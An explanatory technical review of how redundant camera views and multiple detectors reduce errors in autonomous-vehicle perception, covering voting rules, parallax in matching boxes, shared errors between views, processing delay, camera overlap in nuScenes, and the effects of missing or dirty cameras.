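Averaging combines the answers using the model's confidence in each one. Suppose three views give the label "stop sign" scores of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, and the system accepts anything above 0.5. A majority vote would reject the sign by two to one, but the system accepts it because the one high score raises the average to 0.62. With scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.02, the average is 0.41, and the system rejects a sign that a majority vote would have accepted.

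The method reduces errors from low-confidence views but adds errors from high-confidence ones, so it works badly if glare or an unfamiliar object makes the model confidently wrong. Input diversity has a small advantage over model diversity here because all the confidence scores come from the same model. With different models, a 0.7 from one may mean about as much as a 0.9 from another.

Averaging is harder with a detector because a view that misses an object gives no score for it. Suppose one camera reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.9 and two others report nothing. Counting the blanks as zero gives an average of 0.3 and makes averaging behave like a vote. Ignoring them gives 0.9 and makes it behave like the affirmative rule. Engineers have to make this choice explicitly, and it can matter more than the averaging itself.

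The system can average the positions of the boxes too. Weighted Boxes Fusion, a method that Nagao and Machida mention but do not test, averages all the overlapping boxes, giving more weight to confident ones. This makes sense only when the boxes are in the same coordinates, as they are when two models process one image but not when the boxes come from two cameras.

### Merging features inside the network

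All the rules so far combine finished answers, which engineers call late fusion. A network can also combine the views before it produces an answer. Its early layers turn each image into features, lists of numbers that describe edges, textures and parts of objects. The network then joins the features from all views, for instance by averaging them or placing them side by side, and its remaining layers produce a single answer. Some driving networks merge features from several cameras this way.

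Merging features from several views can recover objects that would be missed in every view alone. If a lorry hides the left half of a stop sign from one camera and a post hides the right half from another, the sign may not be detected in either image, so a vote between the two results would miss it too. The merged features can contain both halves. A merged network can also learn to judge depth from the differences between the images.

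In exchange, the system gives up its separate answer for each view, so disagreement between views can't raise an alarm. Engineers also can't measure β, because they can't see when the model would err on one view and succeed on another. Misleading features from one dirty camera can spoil the joint answer. The network may also learn to rely mainly on whichever camera was best in training, so the others contribute little when that camera fails.

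Merging the camera views in one network is also a bigger change to the system than adding a vote. An engineer can add a vote to an existing model without retraining it, whereas a merged network needs training images from all the cameras at once and may need retraining if a camera moves. One compromise is to keep a separate single-camera detector and compare its answers with those of the merged network. The two will still share some errors, especially if they were trained on the same images.

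### Matching detections from different cameras

Nagao and Machida describe a common procedure for deciding, before a vote, which boxes show the same object. It puts the boxes from all views in one list, groups those that have the same class and overlap enough, and applies the voting rule to each group.

The usual measure of overlap is intersection over union, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that don't overlap. Nagao and Machida require at least 0.5, which is also the usual threshold for deciding whether a detection matches a real object.

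Two cameras side by side place the same object at different positions in their images, an effect called parallax. Suppose the cameras point in the same direction a distance b apart, and an object of width w faces them at distance d. If F is the focal length in pixels, the object is Fw/d pixels wide in both images, and its position differs by Fb/d pixels. If we lay one image over the other, the boxes share a width of F(w − b)/d and together cover F(w + b)/d. Their heights are the same, so the overlap is:

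(w − b)/(w + b)

The distance cancels out because a faraway object shifts by fewer pixels, but its box is smaller in the same proportion. The boxes therefore overlap by the same fraction at 5 m and at 100 m. If b is larger than w, they don't overlap at all. For an overlap of at least 0.5, w must be at least 3b, which is 0.9 m for cameras 0.3 m apart and 1.8 m for cameras 0.6 m apart.

| Object | Width | Overlap, cameras 0.3 m apart | Overlap, cameras 0.6 m apart |
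|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.5 m | 0.25 | 0 |
| Stop sign | 0.75 m | 0.43 | 0.11 |
| Car from behind | 1.8 m | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Lorry from behind | 2.5 m | 0.79 | 0.61 |

Without a correction for parallax, software would treat a pedestrian whom both cameras detect perfectly as two people, each seen by one camera. It would then report two pedestrians under the affirmative rule and none under the unanimous rule. Nagao and Machida used cameras 0.3 m and 0.6 m to either side of a central one and describe no such correction, so their software may have failed to match narrow objects even when the detector made no mistake.

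Uncorrected boxes can also match when they shouldn't. Suppose the cameras are 0.6 m apart and two pedestrians stand side by side with the same distance between their centres. The left-hand pedestrian then appears at the same position in the left camera's image as the right-hand pedestrian does in the right camera's image. If each camera misses the other pedestrian, the boxes coincide and the system reports one person, apparently confirmed by both cameras, when there are two.

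To correct for parallax, the software needs the object's distance. It can get this from radar or lidar, or estimate it from where the object touches the road. It then moves one of the boxes by Fb/d pixels. For cameras 0.3 m apart with images 2,000 pixels wide and a 60° field of view, the shift is about 52 pixels at 10 m and 17 pixels at 30 m.

A rough distance estimate is enough. If it is 20% too high, the correction still removes five-sixths of the shift. For cameras 0.3 m apart, the remaining error is equivalent to 5 cm at the object, and the overlap for a pedestrian rises from 0.25 to 0.82. Lowering the threshold is simpler but worse, because it makes false matches more likely in a crowd and still can't match boxes that don't overlap.

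Disagreement about the class causes a similar problem. If the model detects a bicycle in one view and a motorcycle in the same place in the other, the procedure puts the two detections in separate groups. The affirmative rule then reports both, and the unanimous rule discards both, even though the model detected something there in both views. For braking, it would be safer to match boxes by position first and settle the class afterwards.

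### Delay, throughput and energy

Each extra view normally requires another run of the model. With two views, the system can run two copies of the model in parallel or pass both images through one copy. In *Reliability and Performance Evaluation of Two-input Machine Learning Systems*, Wakigami, Machida and Phung-Duc (2023) built both designs from small single-board computers. One board sent the images, one or two boards ran the model, and another compared the answers and discarded them if they differed.

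The model classified handwritten digits, and the second input was a copy of the digit shifted up by one pixel. The system received ten images of each kind per second. The results below are for images arriving at regular intervals.

| | One input | Two parallel copies | One shared copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given that were correct | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Inputs or pairs fully processed | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.96% |
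| Average delay after the later image | 44 ms | 48 ms | 52 ms |
| Average delay after the earlier image | – | 573 ms | 133 ms |

The first row leaves out the cases in which the system gave no answer because the two results differed. The increase from 96.8% to over 99% therefore shows that agreement was a good sign of a correct answer, but it doesn't show that the system read more digits correctly.

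Once both images were available, the second run added only 4 to 8 ms. Most of the longer delays came from waiting for the other image. When images arrived at random intervals, the average delay after the earlier image rose to 3.5 seconds with parallel copies and 0.17 seconds with a shared copy. If one stream runs ahead of the other, the parallel design queues the extra images until their partners arrive, while the shared design discards them. A car at 100 km/h travels almost 100 m in 3.5 seconds, so for a camera system it is better to drop an old image than to wait for its partner.

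Dropping images reduces the number of comparisons. With random arrivals, the shared copy compared 66% of pairs, whereas the parallel copies compared 99%. Makino, Phung-Duc and Machida had predicted a limit of two-thirds in *A Queueing Analysis of Multi-model Multi-input Machine Learning Systems*. This limit arises because, after processing an image from one camera, the model needs one from the other. If each new image is equally likely to come from either camera, it takes two more images on average to get the right one. Each comparison therefore uses an average of three images instead of two.

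Makino and colleagues point out that a car can make up for this loss by taking pictures more often. In their calculations, a shared copy that received 2.5 images per unit of time from each source made about 1.6 comparisons, more than a parallel system that received about 1.4 or 1.5 images from each. The results for regular intervals suggest that cameras avoid most of the problem if they take pictures at the same moment.

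The parallel design used 12.0 W and the shared one 9.0 W. The difference is almost entirely due to the number of boards, which each used about 3 W: the parallel design had four boards and the shared one had three. These figures are therefore a poor guide to the energy a second run would need on a car's computer, where one powerful processor does many jobs.

Processing time is a more useful guide. One run took about 36 ms and the comparison less than 0.05 ms, so voting itself adds almost no time. Running the shared copy twice took 72 ms of the 100 ms between pairs, so it could have handled nearly 14 pairs per second, but not 30. With two cameras at 30 frames per second, a shared model has to process each image in less than 17 ms, and with five cameras in less than 7 ms. A graphics processor can often process several images together faster than one after another, which relaxes these limits.

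A shared copy also has a weakness that doesn't show up in these measurements. If a memory fault corrupts the model, it affects the answers for both views, and they may agree on a wrong result. Two copies on separate processors would probably disagree, so the parallel design can detect a fault that the shared one may miss.

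## What experiments with several cameras have found

Nagao and Machida ran the most direct test of several cameras on one car, using CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They fitted the car with five forward-facing cameras, all 2 m above the road with a 60° field of view. One was in the centre, and the others were 0.3 m and 0.6 m to either side. Each camera took 2,000 images during a drive in one town. The same small detector, YOLOv8n, processed all the images, and the simulator supplied the true bounding box around every object.

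### One detector and up to five cameras

Nagao and Machida started with the centre camera and added the others one at a time, the nearer pair first. They calculated coverage and certainty for each object, and then mAP under three voting rules.

| Measure | 1 camera | 2 cameras | 3 cameras | 4 cameras | 5 cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.806 | 0.845 | 0.867 | 0.886 | 0.903 |
| Certainty | 0.806 | 0.767 | 0.739 | 0.704 | 0.687 |
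| mAP, any view | 0.522 | 0.436 | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.387 |
| mAP, at least half | 0.522 | 0.436 | 0.402 | 0.394 | 0.374 |
| mAP, all views | 0.522 | 0.332 | 0.331 | 0.308 | 0.308 |

With the centre camera alone, the detector was wrong on about 19.4% of objects (1 − 0.806), counting both missed objects and false detections. On about 15.5% of objects, it was wrong with both the centre camera and the one 0.3 m to its left. β is therefore about 0.155/0.194, or 0.80, so the second camera corrected only about one in five of the centre camera's errors.

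If the errors had been independent, β would have been about 0.19, the left camera's own error rate. That rate follows from the table. At least one of the two views was wrong for 23.3% of objects and both were wrong for 15.5%, so the two error rates add up to 38.8%. The centre camera accounts for half of that, which leaves 19.4% for the left camera.

These values are approximate. When only the second camera makes a false detection, the total rises but the number of shared errors does not, so β looks slightly lower than it is. Images with no objects and no detections count as error-free, which lowers both error rates by the same proportion. This leaves β unchanged but makes the errors look less independent than they are.

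The third, fourth and fifth cameras each cut the share of objects that the model got wrong in every view by about two percentage points. With all five cameras, that share was 9.7%, half the error rate of the centre camera alone.

Results for whole images improved much less. The centre camera gave a perfect result for 68.9% of images, and at least one of the five cameras did so for 74.2%. So 83% of the images with errors from the centre camera also had at least one error from each of the other four. Nagao and Machida attribute the smaller improvement to a few objects that the detector consistently misses, since missing one object is enough to prevent a perfect result.

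### A second camera or a second model

Nagao and Machida also gave the centre camera's images to several different detectors. Two detectors, YOLOv8n and RT-DETR, reached a coverage of 0.904, about the same as one detector with five cameras. Five detectors reached 0.956.

The choice of second model matters a great deal. The following table shows the effect of adding a second source to YOLOv8n on the centre camera. The error rates and β follow from the published coverage and certainty, with the same approximations as before.

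| Second source | Its own error rate | Both wrong | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n on the camera 0.3 m to the left | 19% | 15.5% | 0.80 |
| YOLOv5n | 21% | 15.6% | 0.80 |
| SSD | 23% | 15.3% | 0.79 |
| YOLOv11n | 18% | 14.5% | 0.75 |
| RetinaNet | 14% | 10.0% | 0.52 |
| RT-DETR | 18% | 9.6% | 0.49 |
| FCOS | 15% | 7.8% | 0.40 |

RT-DETR gives the fairest comparison with the second camera because their error rates are nearly equal. RT-DETR corrected about half of YOLOv8n's errors, while the camera corrected a fifth. But YOLOv5n, a close relative of YOLOv8n, did no better than the camera, and neither did SSD, which has a different design but makes more errors than any of the others.

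RT-DETR's advantage also disappears for whole images. At least one of the two detectors gave a perfect result for 71.0% of images, compared with 71.3% for one detector on two cameras. RT-DETR found many objects that YOLOv8n had missed, but it seldom gave a perfect result for an image on which YOLOv8n had made an error.

Adding models raised mAP, but adding cameras lowered it. The highest score, 0.609, came from four models when at least half had to agree. But RetinaNet alone scored 0.588, so replacing YOLOv8n with RetinaNet would have achieved most of the improvement. Adding SSD as a fifth model lowered the best score to 0.563.

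Nagao and Machida recommend a third model that has low certainty when paired with each of the first two, because its errors are then less likely to coincide with those models' errors. Their results only partly support this. YOLOv5n had lower certainty than YOLOv11n with both FCOS and SSD, yet adding YOLOv5n to that pair gave slightly lower coverage than adding YOLOv11n did (0.937 against 0.941). Low certainty can also mean that the new model makes many errors. Similarly, a new camera would lower certainty if it were badly placed.

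A second study of joint errors gave more support for using different inputs. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, trained networks to classify small images. Even when they varied the training data, the design and the starting weights, the correlation between two networks' errors stayed close to 0.60. For two networks with the same error rate, that means a β of more than 0.6. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse.

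Giving the networks up to five different flat projections of three-dimensional digits reduced the correlation between their errors more effectively, though the errors were still far from independent. This doesn't contradict the CARLA result, where one detector received nearly the same picture twice. The projections stood in for different sensors, and separate networks processed them, so both the model and the input varied.

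### Why the score fell while coverage rose

Adding a camera can lower a system's mAP, though not its coverage, because mAP depends on the boxes that remain after the vote, and the extra cameras' boxes scored badly. When Nagao and Machida scored every camera against the objects visible from the centre, the centre camera had an mAP of 0.522, the two cameras 0.3 m away had 0.394 and 0.385, and the two 0.6 m away had 0.206 and 0.243. They attribute the decline to objects being partly displaced or hidden in the off-centre views.

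It is unclear why a street should be so much harder to recognise from 0.6 m further left. The cameras' fields of view differ only at the edges. At 10 m, each camera sees a strip about 11.5 m wide, so a camera 0.6 m to the side loses only about 5% of what the centre camera sees.

Uncorrected parallax is a more likely cause, although this is only an inference, based on Nagao and Machida describing no correction. By the overlap formula, a pedestrian's box would overlap the true box too little to count as a match at either distance, and a car's would only just match at 0.6 m. A correct detection that fails to match counts as two errors, a missed object and a false detection. This would explain why the score fell so steeply between 0.3 m and 0.6 m. mAP is normally an average over classes, so a few narrow classes can lower it even if most of the objects are cars.

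However, parallax doesn't explain the coverage and certainty figures equally well. By those figures, the camera 0.3 m to the left made about as many errors as the centre one. If parallax had turned many of its correct detections into errors, certainty would have fallen much further than from 0.806 to 0.767. Perhaps the two calculations matched objects differently, or most of the objects were wide.

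The fall in mAP is therefore weak evidence against extra cameras. The β of 0.80 is better evidence, but parallax may have made it too high. If the left camera correctly detects a pedestrian whom the centre camera misses, but parallax puts the box in the wrong place for the centre view, the pedestrian counts as missed by both. Nagao and Machida have published the true boxes for their images and all the detections, so other researchers could repeat the calculation with a correction for parallax.

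The experiment also covers only a narrow range of conditions. It used one simulated town and one small detector for all the cameras. Images from the same drive are often similar, so 2,000 of them contain far fewer than 2,000 independent scenes. No two cameras were more than 1.2 m apart. Nagao and Machida describe no dirt or faults on individual cameras, which are among the problems a nearby second camera should help with most.

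### An unchanged model with widely separated views

Most other research on multiple views reports only accuracy, so β can't be calculated from it directly. But it covers much larger differences in viewpoint, and some of it uses real photographs.

In *Multi-view Convolutional Neural Networks for 3D Shape Recognition*, Su, Maji and colleagues (2015) rendered objects from ModelNet40, a collection of computer models in 40 categories, from 12 directions, 30° apart. A network trained on ordinary photographs turned each image into a numerical description, which a simple classifier used to label the object. The error rate was 17.0% with one view and 12.5% when the scores from all 12 views were added together.

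Twelve views from all around the object removed only about a quarter of the errors. If the errors had been independent, even a simple majority vote would have failed less than 1% of the time. Many of the objects must have been hard to classify from most directions, perhaps because some categories look alike from any side.

In *Multi-view classification with convolutional neural networks*, Seeland and Mäder (2021) found larger gains with real photographs. They first trained a network on single images and combined its scores for several images without changing it. They then trained additional layers to merge the views. The table shows the resulting error rates.

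| Subject | Views | Best single view | Unchanged network, all views | Trained to merge views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plants, 53 genera | 2 | 18.7% | 10.3% | 5.8% |
| Wild flowers, 775 species | 2 | 10.3% | 5.5% | 3.9% |
| Ants, 82 genera | 3 | 12.4% | 8.6% | 5.5% |
| Cars, 601 models | 5 | 17.7% | 4.3% | 3.3% |

The table's results for the unchanged network come from multiplying the probabilities from all views for each label, which worked better than adding them in all four tests. Multiplication lets one view almost rule out a label by giving it a probability close to zero. This is useful when a flower seems to match a species but the leaf clearly doesn't. It could be dangerous if a dirty camera caused the network to give "pedestrian" a probability close to zero when someone was there.

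The two plant tests put a rough upper limit on β, because the combined answer is usually wrong when both views are. For the 53 genera, the combined answer was wrong in 10.3% of cases and the better view in 18.7%, so β, given an error on the better view, is at most about 10.3/18.7, or 0.55. For the wild flowers, the limit is 0.53. These limits aren't exact, because multiplying scores sometimes selects a label that neither view ranked first. Both are well below the 0.80 for two cameras 0.3 m apart, but the plant tests paired an image of a flower with one of a leaf, and these differ far more than two views of the same street.

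The test with cars looks closer to road use, but it probably overstates the benefit of several views. Seeland and Mäder assembled each set of five photographs (front, back, side and two angles in between) from web pictures of the same model and year, so the photographs could show different individual cars in different places. Bad light or a confusing background in one picture would then be absent from the others, whereas pictures taken of one car at the same moment share the same lighting, dirt and weather.

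### How much of the gain comes from training

A system trained on many views may do better because it receives more images of each object when it is used, or because it learned from more varied images. Only the first is a benefit of input diversity. Koch, Schlüter and Krüger (2025) separate the two effects in *MVIP*. They photographed 308 kinds of industrial part with ten cameras around a table, then varied the number of views in training and in testing.

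| Views in training | Views in testing | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 42.1% |
| 3 | 1 | 14.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 3 | 6.0% |
| 10 | 3 | 6.4% |

Going from one view to three in both training and testing reduced the error rate by 36.1 percentage points. Training on more views accounted for 27.6 of those points, with still only one image of each part in the test. Adding two more test images removed another 8.5 points, more than half of the remaining errors. The three-view system had also learned to merge its images, so the 8.5 points don't measure how much extra images would help an unchanged model.

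Merging more views sometimes lowers accuracy. One of the networks that Koch and colleagues tested merges views by keeping the largest value of each feature. With ordinary training, its accuracy fell from 88.2% with two views to 74.4% with three. When they also trained the network to classify each view separately, its accuracy rose to 95.3% with two views and 94.7% with three. Separate answers for each view are therefore useful in training as well as for detecting disagreement.

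Training the network to merge views mattered less in the older experiment by Su and colleagues. After they adapted the network to ModelNet40, its error rate was 14.9% with one view and 11.4% with 12. Training it to merge the 12 views, using the MVCNN design, lowered the rate to 10.1%.

*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) reports a much larger effect of training. The study compared how well two models and more than 300 people could pick out the object that differed from the others. VGGT, a model trained on many views of the same scenes, had a normalised accuracy of 83.0%, compared with 78.9% for people and 28.5% for DINOv2, the network that VGGT uses to process individual images. This strongly supports training on several views, but it doesn't show that adding a camera to an existing model would help.

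### How many views are useful

The first few views bring most of the gain. *A Deeper Look at 3D Shape Classifiers* (2018) tested MVCNN with between 1 and 12 evenly spaced views and found that four were almost as good as 12. *LM-MCVT* (2025), a newer network for robots, was more accurate but slower with more views, and four gave the best balance. For the industrial parts, accuracy improved most with the second view and levelled off at about five. Su and colleagues' trained MVCNN had an error rate of 10.1% with 12 views and 9.9% with 80.

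More views may help a system classify new kinds of object. *RaGCD* (2026) describes a system that sorts household objects into familiar and new categories, using images and three-dimensional measurements. Its overall error rate fell from 11.9% with one image to 6.3% with eight, and its error rate for new categories fell from 16.1% to 8.8%. For familiar categories, it was most accurate with two images.

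Adding views can make a network that merges them less accurate. In *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025), a network had to find the same point in different images. Its error rose from 0.028 with four views to 0.039 with ten, probably because some of the added views were too far away to be relevant.

These numbers apply to views spread around an object. According to the review *Deep Models for Multi-View 3D Object Recognition* (2024), using images taken from nearly the same direction has the same effect as using only a few views. The five cameras in CARLA are an example, since their lines of sight to an object 30 m ahead are within 2.3° of each other.

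Some tasks need several views because no single one contains the answer. *MultiView-Bench* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can combine three flat views into a correct picture of a three-dimensional arrangement. On one such task, GPT-4o was 20% accurate and GPT-5.6 Terra was 87% accurate. Newer models are much better at connecting images, but the test doesn't measure how often a second view corrects an error a model made with the first.

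### When some of the views are missing

Most of these experiments supply every view of every object, which real cameras often can't do. In *Multi-View Ensemble Learning With Missing Data*, Greer, Rakla and colleagues (2023) studied a system that used four cameras inside a car to watch the driver's hands. The system had to determine where each hand was, for example on the steering wheel or in the driver's lap, and whether it held a phone, a drink or a tablet. All four cameras had a usable view of the hand in fewer than 3% of the test cases.

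Each camera had its own separately trained network, so the models differed as well as the inputs. When a view was missing, the network received a black image. The table shows accuracy averaged over the classes.

| Method | Left hand, position | Right hand, position | Left hand, object | Right hand, object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single camera | 95.2% | 78.5% | 95.2% | 83.6% |
| Average of the four networks' scores | 47.0% | 20.5% | 27.7% | 33.4% |
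| One network trained to merge all views | 99.1% | 98.8% | 97.8% | 98.6% |

Averaging the scores was far worse than using the best camera alone. Greer and colleagues attribute this to overconfident networks. A network that receives a black image still produces an answer, based on where hands usually are when they aren't visible to that camera. Giving more weight to the more accurate networks didn't help, partly because the weights differed too little to suppress a bad network's scores.

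Black images can't fully explain the low accuracy, because another method that ignored every camera without a detected hand was still only 34% to 40% accurate. Even in the few cases with all four views, averaging identified the object correctly only 51% of the time for the left hand and 43% for the right. The weaker cameras evidently outvoted the better ones, which can happen whenever views are combined by vote.

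The merged network did much better because it could learn which cameras to rely on in each situation. A missing view can also be informative, since a hand that one camera can't see is more likely to be somewhere that another can. But the accuracy of 98% to 99% may be optimistic. The recordings came from only 19 people, and Greer and colleagues say they divided the frames between training and testing, but not that they kept each person's frames in only one set. If the same person appeared in both, some test images may have been almost identical to training images.

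### Pedestrians in crowds

Cameras around a public square can see people from very different sides, so a pedestrian hidden from one is often visible to another. Researchers commonly test multi-camera detection systems on WildTrack, a set of recordings from seven cameras. The cameras cover an area of 12 by 36 m, according to *Learning to Select Camera Views* (2023). The systems usually merge the camera views into a map of the ground and mark each person's position on it, which avoids having to match the boxes around people between images.

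*Bringing Generalization to Deep Multi-View Pedestrian Detection* (2021) compares the maps from one such network with three, four, five and six cameras. The positions became more accurate with more cameras. The comparison is visual and does not count how often all the cameras missed the same person. The study also trained the network on one set of cameras and tested it on another, which is harder because a network can come to depend on the camera positions it learned from.

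The more recent *MVDGC* (2026) reports that the remaining errors are concentrated near the edges of the area, where only one or two cameras may see a person clearly and the person may appear very small. In the middle, the system can often use other cameras' views of the head or shoulders to locate someone whose legs are hidden. To reduce errors at the edges, the network learns to give more weight to the one or two cameras that see each person clearly. A pedestrian near the edge may have seven cameras nearby but only one useful view, so the average benefit of seven cameras would be a poor guide to that person's safety.

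## How autonomous vehicles use overlapping cameras

The cameras on an autonomous vehicle mostly look in different directions, because their main job is to leave no direction unwatched. One camera per direction is enough for that. The car gets a second view of an object only where two cameras' fields of view overlap, so a car with six or eight cameras may still see most of the traffic around it only once. (Engineers also call all-round vision "coverage", which is unrelated to the coverage of errors.)

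### How much of the street two cameras see

*nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes the six-camera layout of the cars used to record one of the most widely used driving datasets, in Boston and Singapore. The five front and side cameras each have a 70° field of view and point 55° from the next, while the rear camera has a 110° field of view. The six fields add up to 460°, so 100° of the full circle must be covered twice. *Modeling and Measuring Redundancy in Multisource Multimodal Data for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) lists four overlaps of 15° and two of 20°.

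| Angle from straight ahead, on either side | Cameras that see it |
|---|---|
| 0° to 20° | Front |
| 20° to 35° | Front and front side |
| 35° to 75° | Front side |
| 75° to 90° | Front side and back side |
| 90° to 125° | Back side |
| 125° to 145° | Back side and rear |
| 145° to 180° | Rear |

Therefore, 28% of all directions are visible to two cameras, and no direction is visible to three. Only the front camera sees the 40° straight ahead, where the next traffic light and the car in front usually are.

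If we treat the cameras as being in the same place, a pedestrian standing 3 m to the side of the car's path enters the overlap between the front and side cameras when the car is about 8 m away, and leaves it at about 4 m. At 50 km/h, the car covers that stretch in 0.3 seconds. Even braking hard at 7 m/s², it would need almost 14 m to stop, so the second view comes too late for the car to stop before it reaches the pedestrian.

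Objects fall into the overlaps even less often than the angles suggest, probably because traffic is concentrated ahead of the car and behind it. *DETR3D* (2021), which presents a detector that processes all six cameras together, reports that only 9.7% of the labelled objects in the nuScenes validation set have a centre that more than one camera can see. A second view can therefore correct only a small share of errors. If a detector errs equally often on all objects, and β in the overlaps is 0.80, as it was for neighbouring cameras in the CARLA simulation, the second view would correct a fifth of the errors on a tenth of the objects, or about 2% of all errors.

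The cameras also get poor views of objects in the overlaps, because an overlap lies at the edge of both images, where the frame often cuts objects off. *Graph-DETR3D* (2022) reports that DETR3D and FCOS3D, which processes each camera separately, both scored about 9 mAP points lower on objects in the overlaps than on objects in general.

Processing the cameras together recovers some of the loss. On objects in the overlaps, the best version of DETR3D had an mAP of 0.268, compared with 0.229 for the best version of FCOS3D. The two networks differ in other ways too, so the second view may not explain the whole difference. Parallax does not distort this comparison, because nuScenes matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres on the ground, using limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m, and not by how much their boxes overlap in the images.

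Zhou and colleagues tested whether the duplicate views help in training. When two cameras showed the same object and one image cut off much more of it, they deleted the object's label from that image. In three of the six nuScenes overlaps, the detector YOLOv8 then scored 0.02 to 0.04 higher, and in the other three it matched the original score. On the larger Argoverse 2 collection, every level of deletion lowered the score slightly, from 0.640 to between 0.604 and 0.630. The nuScenes test used only ten short scenes, so the Argoverse result deserves more weight. Neither result is direct evidence about β, because they removed labels from the training data, not cameras from the car.

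Two cameras with overlapping views may also photograph the same object at different moments. On the nuScenes cars, each camera fires when the rotating laser scanner (lidar) on the roof sweeps past the centre of its view. The lidar turns 20 times a second, so neighbouring cameras 55° apart fire about 8 milliseconds apart. An object approaching at 100 km/h moves about 20 cm in that time.

### Forward cameras with different lenses

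Some newer layouts have extra cameras facing forward, where nuScenes had only one. Argoverse 2 has seven cameras in a ring and a forward-facing pair. The layout in *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (2026) has six cameras around the car, a long-range camera and a forward-facing pair, all synchronised by hardware. A matched pair can measure distance from the shift between its two images, which one camera cannot do.

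A long-range camera mainly adds a view at a larger scale. *Scalable Primitives for Generalized Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021) describes a car with two forward cameras mounted close together, with fields of view of 80° and 27°. If both images are 2,000 pixels wide, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall at a distance of 100 m is about 20 pixels tall in the wide image and 71 in the narrow one. Both images show the pedestrian from almost the same direction, so the pair can correct errors caused by too little detail but seldom those caused by an awkward pose or an obstruction.

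The narrow camera's field of view lies entirely inside the wide camera's, so the wide camera provides a second view of everything the narrow one captures. For objects visible to both, a network that used both cameras scored 4 points higher in average precision than one that used a single camera, and located objects 8 cm more accurately. These gains are modest given how much the cameras differ in scale, but the comparison covers objects at all distances, and the benefit should be greatest for the most distant ones.

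The advantage of overlapping cameras disappears outside the narrow camera's field of view. At 30 m, that field is about 14 m wide, which includes the pavement on an ordinary street but not a cyclist approaching from a side road.

### From several images to one map

Current driving networks usually combine all the cameras into a single map of the surroundings seen from above, which engineers call a bird's-eye view. The process has four steps:

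1. The same image network processes every camera's picture and turns it into features.
2. The system looks up each camera's calibration, which also records how the lens bends light.
3. The network uses the calibration to transfer the features from the images to positions around the car.
4. A final set of layers reads the map and returns a list of objects, each with a class and a box in three dimensions.

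Networks differ mainly in the third step. Some, such as BEVDet, work outwards from the image. Because a pixel shows a direction but not a distance, the network estimates how likely each distance is, spreads the pixel's features along the line of sight accordingly, and adds them to the map squares below.

Others work backwards from the map. For a given position, they calculate where it would appear in each image and collect the features from there. If a point is X metres to the right of a camera's line of sight and Z metres ahead, its horizontal position in the image is:

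u = c + F × X/Z

Here c is the centre of the image and F is the focal length in pixels. The nuScenes front camera produces images 1,600 pixels wide, so c is 800 and F is about 1,143. A point 20 m ahead and 3 m to the right appears at pixel 971. No other camera sees it, so its map square gets features from only one image. A point 27.5° to the right is in the middle of an overlap. It appears about 205 pixels from the right edge of the front image and the same distance from the left edge of the next one, and the network combines the features from both. DETR3D uses this method for possible objects, and BEVFormer uses it for every square of the map.

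A third network, PETR, learns in training which features belong together instead of calculating these positions explicitly. To do this, it attaches information about each pixel's line of sight to the features.

With the map, the system doesn't need to match boxes between cameras, because each object has one position on the ground. But as with any merging of features, the system no longer has a separate answer from each camera, so it loses any sign that they disagreed.

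An engineer could get roughly separate answers by running the network twice, each time with a different camera blanked out. Where the two cameras overlap, the results would depend on different images and could reveal a disagreement. This would double the processing and give fair results only if the network's training had included blank images. It would also add nothing in the 260° that only one camera covers.

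### Losing a camera

A lost camera shows how much the network depended on it. Researchers test this by blanking out one image and leaving the rest unchanged.

*Benchmarking Multi-View BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole and Fisheye Cameras* (2026) tested BEVFormer, BEVDet and PETR on a car with two ordinary cameras at the front and very wide fisheye cameras at the sides. Removing the front-left camera reduced BEVDet's mean average precision (mAP) by only 3.7%, though the other two models lost more. The front-right camera covered much of the same road. No other camera had a view similar to that of the left side camera, and all three models lost about half of their mAP when it was removed.

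*Distortion-Aware PETR for BEV Object Detection with Mixed Pinhole-Fisheye Cameras* (2026) went further and removed both front cameras.

| Cameras lost | PETR, mAP | Version adapted to fisheye images, mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Front left | 26.4% | 28.6% |
| Both front cameras | 3.9% | 17.5% |

PETR still worked without one of the two front cameras but almost stopped working without both. The adapted version did better because it could make more use of the fisheye images from the sides.

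The paper also notes that detection gains little from the redundancy between the two front cameras, even though their fields of view overlap a great deal. Both findings follow from the cameras' similarity, which means that either one can replace the other well but using both adds little. A test with a missing camera measures how well the remaining camera replaces it and can't be used to estimate β.

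Some methods try to make up for a missing image. *M²-Occ* (2026) does so for networks that divide the space around the car into small cubes and predict what fills each one. It scores them by the intersection over union of the predicted and true filled space.

| Missing camera | Ordinary network | With M²-Occ |
|---|---|---|
| Rear | 23.5% | 27.9% |
| Front | 24.0% | 29.3% |
| Front left | 29.8% | 30.5% |

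The improvement came from large surfaces. With the rear camera missing, the repair raised the score for road surface from 28.1% to 34.2%, but lowered the score for pedestrians from 8.7% to 6.0% and for traffic cones from 7.4% to 5.5%. This is probably because a network can guess from the neighbouring images that the road continues behind the car, but not that a person is standing at a particular spot. An engineer who looked only at the overall score would think the repair had made the car safer, even though it had made the car worse at detecting pedestrians.

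### Dirty and displaced cameras

A dirty camera can be harder to handle than a missing one, because it still delivers an image and the network may rely on it. *Minimizing Occlusion Effect on Multi-View Camera Perception in BEV with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (2025) imitates rain, moisture and fog on the lens by laying dirt patterns from another collection over nuScenes images. In the nuScenes layout, no other camera sees the directions at the centre of the front camera's view. If mud covered that part of the lens, even a network that detected the mud could fill the gap only from earlier frames or another type of sensor.

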